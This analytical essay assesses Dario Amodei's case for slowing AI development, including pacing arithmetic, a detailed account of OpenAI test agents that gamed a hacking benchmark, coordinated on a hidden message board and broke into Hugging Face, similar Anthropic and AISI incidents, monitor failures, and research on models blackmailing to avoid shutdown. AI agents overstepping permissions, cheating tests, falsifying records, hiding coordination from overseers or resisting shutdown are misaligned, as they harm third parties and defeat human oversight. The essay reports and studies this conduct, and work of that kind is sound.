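A slowdown also has to be large enough to gain the time Amodei wants. He fears that agents could be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If that counts as a critical level of capability, halving the pace of development would delay it by another six to twelve months. The table extends the calculation to slower rates, starting from a horizon of 27 hours.

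| Pace | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | Time gained if the critical level is 6 months away at full speed | Time gained if it is 12 months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.6 months | 10.1 times | 272 hours | None | None |
| Half | 7.2 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 6 months | 12 months |
| One third | 10.8 months | 2.2 times | 58 hours | 12 months | 24 months |
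| One fifth | 18 months | 1.6 times | 43 hours | 24 months | 48 months |

Amodei is plainly right about half pace. Horizons would double about as often as they did before the recent acceleration, and few people thought AI was developing slowly then. After a year, models could complete tasks that take about two working weeks, instead of nearly seven at full pace. But half pace gains his "extra year or two" only if the critical level is at least a year away. If that level is six months away, companies would have to slow to between a third and a fifth of full pace to gain that time. At a fifth, the horizon would grow by only 60 percent in a year, which researchers would notice even if most users did not.

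The calculation assumes that the full-speed trend stays at 3.6 months. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, progress after the same fractional cut would be faster than the table shows, and AI would reach the critical level sooner than a constant trend implies. Time horizons also leave out much of what makes progress seem fast to users, such as lower prices, greater reliability and new products built on existing models.

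### Whether safety work can speed up too

The agents that speed up capabilities research can also write code for alignment experiments. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building them, since an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". If safety work speeds up just as much, it need not fall further behind capabilities, and slowing AI down could delay the tools that safety researchers need. The AI Futures Project supports pacing but accepts part of this point. It wants most of the extra time to come late, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance.

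Some safety work is probably speeding up as fast as other AI work. OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring training runs, which is one way to catch misaligned behaviour early. They do badly at writing inference code, which is mostly for running models for users. The difference between fast and slow work at OpenAI therefore doesn't closely match the difference between capabilities and safety work.

Other safety work depends on judgements that are harder to automate. Designing evaluations is central to this work, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. A capabilities researcher can often tell from a score that a change has worked, but a safety researcher who sees a model behave well still has to find out why, because models typically recognise tests and behave better in them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

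The AI Futures Project also warns that a misaligned model might sabotage research meant to detect its misalignment, or shape its successor to share its aims. People would therefore have to check the model's safety research closely, which would use up some of the time it saved. OpenAI writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

How far safety work lags also depends on how companies use their computing power. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall, so restricting one model does not by itself free computing power for safety work.

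Amodei's premise is therefore too strong if it means that the same tools cannot speed up safety work. It is more plausible for the parts of that work that need human judgement or independent checking. Even if AI sped up all technical safety research as much as capabilities research, legislatures and outside inspectors would have less time to respond to each new model. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and was already using AI for much of its data analysis. At the current rate, time horizons grow by about 60 percent in that time.

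## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

Amodei's second reason for slowing down is an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well they could break into software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei accepts that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries about what a more capable group of agents would do if it behaved the same way.

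Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave fuller accounts on 26 August. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' recorded reasoning. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact confidential details. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

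### The test

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it had switched off some of the protections that customers' models have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

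ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs in its tasks cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal system that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks, and the attack on Hugging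 Face could not have improved their scores.

### The attack

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler aim, looking up the answers. Both describe the agents as trying to pass a test, and neither reports any wish to harm Hugging Face.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Agents got into the company's servers the next day, and hundreds stopped other work to join in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part.

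Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results might help the other agents. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained records that agents had falsified. These were small trials, and in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

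The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Detection and damage

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, using an AI model that sorts through security alerts. OpenAI took longer to notice, despite warnings. Its agents had been improvising message boards since May. Late that month, one of its teams saw an agent using one, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The people leading the response to the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

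After losing access to Hugging Face, agents continued to attack OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert on 19 July, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been, because the attackers had used them. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew of it, according to Reuters reporting cited in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

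The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The only customer-facing data the agents compromised was in five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the incident also involved accounts on four other services. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models afterwards, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

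About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule like Huang's against releasing unsafe products would not have prevented the attack. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but with its filters against hacking turned off.

### Incidents involving other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected.

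In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

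Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had treated the real systems as part of a simulation. It revised that view on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, after a longer investigation concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about harm. In each case, though, a single agent was working on its assigned exercise and did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

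The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour when it tested several companies' models with internet access deliberately switched on. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

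### From Hugging Face to the whole internet

Amodei argues that a swarm, a large group of agents working together, could have done catastrophic damage in July if it had been just as misaligned but more capable. He warns that in the next 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control.

| | What happened in July | What Amodei fears |
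|---|---|---|
| Reach | Hugging Face, part of OpenAI's network and accounts on four other services | The entire internet |
| Persistence | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face | A lasting botnet |
| Damage | Minimal, in Amodei's own words | Potentially hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Agents' aim | To pass a test | Not specified |

Amodei calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective", which is too strong. Those that sacrificed their scores often believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and some hesitated or backed out. They also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop. But his argument depends only on agents being willing to keep attacking systems they have no permission to touch, and several hundred of them did.

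OpenAI found that some of the agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. A more capable swarm could hijack a great many computers for a similarly minor reason, even if controlling the internet was not its goal.

Amodei's argument is weaker on whether such agents would accept damage on the scale he describes. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful under other circumstances. Some agents refused to attack Hugging Face, so some limits held, and perhaps more would refuse if the harm were plainly enormous. But the harm to Hugging Face was clear enough for agents to call it unethical, and most of them still took part.

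Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, or March to September 2027, is an informed guess, since he can see models that the public can't. The trend in time horizons can't confirm his dates, because nobody has shown how long a horizon agents would need to take over much of the internet. His prediction has not yet been tested.

### Whether it would happen again

OpenAI's security team erased the agents' first message board on 6 July, but other agents had built a new one by 8 July. OpenAI attributes this behaviour partly to training. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. The company is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

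Anthropic's experiments suggest that newer models behave better, but not well enough to rule out a repeat. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might be more careful on the real internet. Amodei's assumption of a "similar level of misalignment" may therefore be too pessimistic. But even a much lower rate could be dangerous when a company runs thousands of agents at once, because one agent that finds a way in can share it with the others.

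Ordinary customers are less likely to see such behavior. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The danger is greatest inside AI companies, where staff test new models with fewer safeguards.

### Whether defences are keeping up

Better monitoring would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI already used AI to check the reasoning of many of its agents for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must pause the training or testing if they can't show within 30 minutes that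 an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm.

But these monitors can fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A more capable model may produce more convincing reasoning.

Defences outside the AI companies are uneven. Hugging Face caught its intruders and used AI to complete in hours an analysis that would usually take days. But safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model instead. Most of the agents had also stopped running before Hugging Face shut out the rest, so it never had to expel them all at once. The organisations that Claude broke into fared worse, even though Claude used only basic techniques. Amodei's scenario would require attackers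 to outpace defenders across much of the internet. These cases make that plausible for poorly protected systems, but do not show how quickly better-protected ones are improving.

### One company's failure or the industry's

A sceptic can reasonably see the attack as a failure of containment at OpenAI. The company gave persistent agents impossible tasks, left its monitors off and restarted the tests after missing two months of warnings. It can correct all these mistakes without slowing the rest of the industry. Anthropic's incidents partly support this reading, since Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them.

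Amodei replies that similar, though less severe, incidents have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Together with the findings from Anthropic and AISI, this is good evidence that agents from different companies will overstep their limits to complete a task. There is much less evidence that other companies' agents would organise in their hundreds. The messages in AISI's test are the nearest parallel, but they involved only a few agents.

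Altman called the attack a "wake-up call" at Dreamforce and has not treated it as OpenAI's problem alone. OpenAI describes it as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had already used the phrase "wake-up call" in July, in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning. OpenAI has a reason to present its failure as everyone's problem, so Anthropic's admissions about its own models are stronger evidence that the problem is widespread.

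Repairing containment once would not be enough. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the attack, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. As models get better at finding such flaws, each company has to strengthen its containment at least as quickly. The attack supports slowing AI development, rather than just improving security, only if companies can't keep up while developing models at full speed.

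## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Slower development would give companies time to repair their models and safeguards, but it would help only if they used the time to do so. In his September essay, Amodei writes that "the stakes are too high for pacing to be an empty exercise". He argues that if companies spent even an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

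Amodei's premise is that researchers can now learn a great deal from the models themselves. He thinks the models of 2023 were too simple for this but calls current ones an "almost endless gold mine of insight". What investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from the agents' recorded reasoning supports him.

### What companies would do with the time

Ball summarises the four kinds of work Amodei names. "Operational excellence" covers monitoring, sandboxing (isolating agents from other systems) and cleaning up training environments and data. Alignment work trains models to behave well. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Testing and evaluation would produce a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

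Operational work is the most predictable way to use extra time to improve safety. OpenAI could probably have prevented the July attack with monitoring that it already used elsewhere. Training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, also need this kind of work, because a badly designed one rewards cheating. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December that the company has thousands of these environments and that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. Checking them all takes a lot of work, so an extra year would clearly help.

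Progress in interpretability is much less predictable, because nobody can predict when the remaining discoveries will come. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had given researchers "a real chance of success" at revealing a model's inner workings, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. More time would help researchers close that gap.

### Evidence that alignment work pays

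Anthropic has had some success in training models to behave well in situations unlike those they trained on. Earlier research placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*. The full report on the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

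Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in one comparison, showing a model examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut its blackmail rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the same examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3 percent.

The researchers then tried training material that looked much less like the test. In it, the model advises a user who faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a short piece of text) worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. Training on cases like the test also raised scores on that test but did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with the advice and with documents about the principles Anthropic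 wants Claude to follow.

This is good evidence for Amodei, because no company can foresee every situation its agents will meet. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the time of the post had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but that did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than Haiku 4.5, still broke into a real company's database during a hacking exercise.

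Anthropic also made these gains months before Amodei called for a slowdown. A supporter of Huang could fairly cite them as evidence that companies can fix such problems without slowing down.

### Evidence that a year or two may be too little

When Kutasov and colleagues tried the more obvious training, scores rose on one test but results on separate audits did not improve. Other fixes may fail in the same way. If most fixes work only in narrow contexts, companies will need many of them and will not know which contexts they have missed.

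Each such gap strengthens the case for slowing down but makes it less likely that one or two years will be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", even if AI speeds up safety research. *We're not ready*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that nobody could put a timeline on the scientific breakthroughs alignment needs, and that even decades might not be enough.

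Amodei wrote in his November essay that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz had already written in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the outcome depends on what AI safety requires. He thinks Anthropic can probably succeed if safety mainly takes operational excellence and people who care about it, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that.

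Amodei's September claim that extra time could greatly reduce the risk is easier to defend than his November one. The AI Futures Project, which is far more pessimistic than he is, gives an example in which AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Rules that limit each company's assessed risk lower that chance to about 40 percent, which is a large reduction but still leaves an enormous risk. The numbers are only illustrative, and the reduction may not come from extra time alone, because such rules would also reward safer designs.

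*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that an objection to slowing down should still hold if loss of control is a serious danger. The four objections below meet that standard.

### Safety researchers need newer models

New generations of AI fail in ways that older ones could not, so researchers who study only today's models may solve the wrong problems. Amodei's comparison of the 2023 models to bacteria is open to this objection, because by 2028 researchers may see the models he now calls a gold mine in much the same way.

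But training would continue under pacing, so researchers would still get new models, only less often. They can also apply lessons from one generation to the next, as Anthropic did when it worked on the failures of Claude 4 and later models then got perfect scores.

Newer models may also be harder to study. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main current methods of checking alignment to become less effective as models improve, and expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If he is right, researchers have a reason to learn what they can before that happens. The objection therefore counts more against one long halt at today's level of capability than against slower progress through several levels.

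### Chips accumulate during a slowdown

If a rule limits training while factories continue to make AI chips, companies will have far more computing power when the rule ends. They could then train a much larger model without first building the intermediate models that safety researchers would otherwise have studied.

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, and that better algorithms make the same computing power about three times as effective each year. As a rough calculation, suppose a rule froze the size of training runs for two years. Algorithms would continue to improve, so progress that would have taken one year would take about 2.3 to 2.5 years (ln(12)/ln(3) to ln(15)/ln(3)). When the freeze ended, companies would have enough chips for a run 16 to 25 times as large. If they returned to the old trend immediately,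 the delay in reaching a critical level of capability would depend on how far away that level was when the freeze began.

| Time to critical level at full speed | Time with a two-year freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 14 months | About 8 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 24 months or more | Unchanged | None |

The objection is therefore decisive against a freeze that ends before AI would have become dangerous anyway. It is weaker if Amodei is right that the danger is 6 to 12 months away, because the freeze then delays the danger by most of a year, even though companies catch up afterwards. The calculation assumes that capability depends only on training runs and algorithms, and that algorithms do not improve faster as AI does more of the research.

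Governments could prevent the jump by raising the limit in steps, with safety checks at each one. They would have to monitor more than chips, though. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause, companies could generate training data for later use and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

### Companies may spend the time on capabilities

A limit on one part of development gives companies a reason to work harder on the rest. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies facing a limit on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods.

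Reinforcement learning can produce large gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Kaplan also thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment, so a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards the more dangerous method. Delaying one training run may also achieve little, since Lifland estimates that a six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued.

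*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic plans to build the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead over rivals on alignment research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month. If so, rivals would overtake Anthropic if it slowed down alone to get Amodei's extra year or two.

Rules could make companies spend some of the time on safety. The AI Futures Project would start by reserving about 5 percent of their computing power for published safety research. This share is small enough that companies could misuse all of it without doing great harm, and regulators could raise it once it was producing useful safety work. However, because the research would be published, a company might leave its best methods out of the experiments to keep them secret, which would make the results less relevant to its most advanced models.

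The group also doubts that rules on near-term risk would encourage long-term research. Companies might improve their monitoring and sandboxes but neglect interpretability, where a slowdown could matter most.

### Nobody has said what would end the slowdown

Under Amodei's September definition, companies take "adequate time," but he doesn't say how to judge what is adequate. Without a test, a company can claim it has taken enough time whenever it wants to speed up, and a cautious regulator can always ask for another year.

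*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes common limits on development that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, so better predictions give a lower number. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

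Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but thinks this measure alone would make a poor limit. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also objects that a company could make its number look worse without weakening the model. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models seem closer to any fixed limit because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does.

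These objections concern when a slowdown should begin. Pachocki gives an example of when it should end: once researchers have developed a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. That would be useful, but he doesn't specify how well the successor must work. Kaplan suggests tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If companies agreed on a threshold for the ability to evade monitoring, it could become the missing standard.

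A convincing test would measure whether models behave better in situations their developers have not seen. Outside evaluators could write new scenarios after training ends and count how often agents exceed their permissions. If the true rate of violations is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/r. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July, so a test of this size is feasible.

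Tests in which models broke no rules would prove little if the models could detect that they were being tested, so evaluators would also need to measure how well monitors work. They could train some models to misbehave secretly and count how many the monitors caught. Extra time would have helped if each more capable model broke fewer rules in newly written scenarios and monitors caught more of the models trained to misbehave. Better scores on old tests alone might only show that companies had trained their models to pass them.

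## The claim that AI delivers 5 to 10 percent of its potential value

If AI companies slow down, people will wait longer for the benefits of better models. At Dreamforce, Amodei argued that his audience would lose little by waiting, because businesses get only 5 to 10 percent of the value that AI could already give them. The figure looks like a guess, but his argument would hold even if the figure were quite far off. A more serious problem is that the argument leaves out the benefits that only better models could provide.

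### What Amodei said

虎嗅网 has the fullest account of the exchange. Benioff asked what business leaders in the hall and watching online should be doing now. Amodei answered that even if frontier models stopped improving that day, industry would have realised at most 5 to 10 percent of the value this generation of the technology could deliver.

Amodei's example came from Anthropic's sales department. Its commercial chief, Paul, still tracks sales in Salesforce but no longer reads through the dashboards. He asks Claude for the week's ten largest deals and the ten that Anthropic is most likely to lose, then asks what the stalled deals have in common and how to rescue them. Amodei argued that models have been able to do this for some time, but few organisations know how to build it into their work.

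The example was also close to a product demonstration. Telling the audience that it was missing most of the value of current AI gave it a good reason to buy more. Salesforce and Anthropic had announced Claudeforce on 26 August, according to Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2026 Media Resources*. It comes with 37 ready-made sales skills. *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reported that by the time of the conference, 40 customers were testing it privately and up to 1,000 had joined a public trial.

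The figure is the value businesses now get from AI as a share of what they could get by using the same models fully. It does not mean that the models work at a tenth of their ability. Russia's state broadcaster, RT, makes that mistake in the headline of *CEO de Anthropic revela qué porcentaje de las capacidades de la IA* (2026), which refers to the share of AI's "capabilities" in use. The article itself, which relays a Bloomberg report, correctly refers to potential. Claude might be able to analyse a stalled deal perfectly and still produce no value if nobody asked it to, or if the sales team ignored the answer.

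Reporters also differ on what the 5 to 10 percent is measured against. 정 describes it as AI's total potential, which could include models not yet built, while 虎嗅网 limits it to the potential of the current generation. Only 虎嗅网's version fits Amodei's condition that models stop improving, since a business cannot get the value of future models by making better use of today's.

One introductory paragraph in Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Anthropic-CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) mentions AI's barely used potential and Amodei's surprise at how fast AI is spreading through the economy. Both can be true, because AI use can grow very quickly and still be small relative to its potential.

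### Where the number comes from

虎嗅网, 정 and RT mention no study or calculation behind the figure. Amodei has relevant knowledge, since Anthropic can see how much its customers use Claude and roughly what for. But it can't see how much money customers made from an answer, or which profitable uses they never thought of.

A proper estimate would be very hard to make. Someone would have to list the work that today's models could do in each kind of business, judge where they do it well enough, and put a price on the results. They would then have to subtract the cost of checking the models' work and reorganising the staff around it. Reasonable people could disagree widely at each stage, so a range as narrow as 5 to 10 percent seems to be an impression rather than a measurement.

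Two similar numbers were already circulating. According to Millward, Salesforce's partners told the bank Morgan Stanley that only a high single-digit percentage of customers had actively scaled up Agentforce, Salesforce's main product for building agents. At the previous year's Dreamforce, analysts at theCUBE, a technology broadcaster, said that AI projects mostly deliver measurable value at about 11 percent of enterprises. Both numbers are shares of companies, though, and a small share of companies could obtain a large share of the value.

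Businesses are getting better at measuring the value AI delivers. *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026) reports that Salesforce now charges for its customer-service agents only when they resolve a customer's issue without handing it to a person. A company that pays this way knows how many issues its agents resolved, but not how many they could have resolved with better data or more authority.

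### What surveys and productivity figures can show

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Most firms, then, have barely started. But the figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI, since a firm that drafts the occasional email with it counts the same as one that has rebuilt its sales department around it.

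*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent said they used it daily. Frequent use is a better sign of value than having tried AI once, but it does not measure value, since one weekly question about which deals are failing could be worth more than a hundred daily requests to tidy up prose.

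McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. This is compatible with Amodei's lower figure, because a company counts towards the 37 percent however small its gain. If each of those companies obtained a fifth of the possible value, the rest obtained nothing, and potential value were equal across companies, the overall share would be 7.4 percent.

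Output per hour is the broadest measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that nonfarm businesses produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter than a year earlier. This was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so AI has not visibly accelerated the whole economy. The figure also reflects new machinery, better management and everything else that affects productivity. It leaves out some of AI's benefits, such as a free answer that saves someone an evening's work at home.

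These sources all record what has happened, so none of them measures Amodei's denominator, which is the value AI would deliver if every business used today's models as well as it could. Productivity figures do show how large his claim is. If AI has so far raised output per hour by 1 percent, and that is 5 to 10 percent of what today's models could achieve, full use of them would raise output per hour by 10 to 20 percent. That is equivalent to five to nine years of growth at 2.1 percent.

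The surveys therefore support the weaker claim that use of AI is shallow and could grow much further. They are about equally consistent with a figure of 3 percent or 30 percent.

### How long today's models could keep businesses busy

Amodei's argument works without an exact figure as long as businesses have enough unused value left to keep them occupied during a slowdown. If models stopped improving and the value businesses obtain doubled every year, it would take about 4.3 years to rise from 5 percent to 100 percent of the potential value. Starting from 10 percent, it would take about 3.3 years.

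More generally, if businesses obtain *s* percent of the possible value today and that amount grows *g*-fold each year, they reach 100 percent after ln(100/*s*) / ln(*g*) years. The table shows the results for different starting shares and growth rates.

| Share obtained today | Years to 100% if value grows by half each year | If it doubles each year | If it triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
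| 5% | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. If businesses now obtain 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value, as he claims, they would still have unused value after two years even if the amount they obtained tripled annually. If it doubled annually, they would run out within two years only if they already obtained more than 25 percent, so this part of his argument would hold even if the true figure were two and a half times the top of his range.

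It is hard to say which growth rate is realistic. The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* reports that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce had risen 169 percent in a year, closer to tripling than doubling, to $800 million. Knight reports that Asymbl, where "digital workers" make up half the workforce, put their effect on its productivity at about $13 million this year, up from about $5 million. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, and Asymbl is an unusually keen adopter. The Census figures rose only gradually and McKinsey's did not rise at all, so growth across the economy is probably much slower than at these two companies.

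Growth would also slow as businesses approached the limit, because the easiest uses come first. An S-shaped curve is a common model for this. If the ratio of obtained to unobtained value doubled each year, businesses starting at 5 percent would take about 4 years to obtain half of the possible value and about 7 to obtain 90 percent. The unused value would last even longer than in the table.

All these calculations assume a freeze, which Amodei does not want. Under pacing, models would continue to improve and the limit would rise.

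### Whether waiting would cost customers little

Slowing AI development can be costly even for a business that uses little of AI's potential value. Suppose a business could obtain $100 of value from today's models but obtains $10. Over the next year, it learns to use AI better and obtains 20 percent of the potential value. If AI development continues at full speed, better models raise the potential to $200 and the business obtains $40. If companies slow down, the potential rises only to $140 and the business obtains $28, which is 30 percent less.

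A business would lose that same 30 percent whether it started out using half of AI's potential or a hundredth, so the 5 to 10 percent figure can't show that slowing down would lose little value. Amodei's argument also depends on the business being held back by its own ability to change. If it can absorb only $20 of value next year however good the models are, it loses nothing when they improve more slowly.

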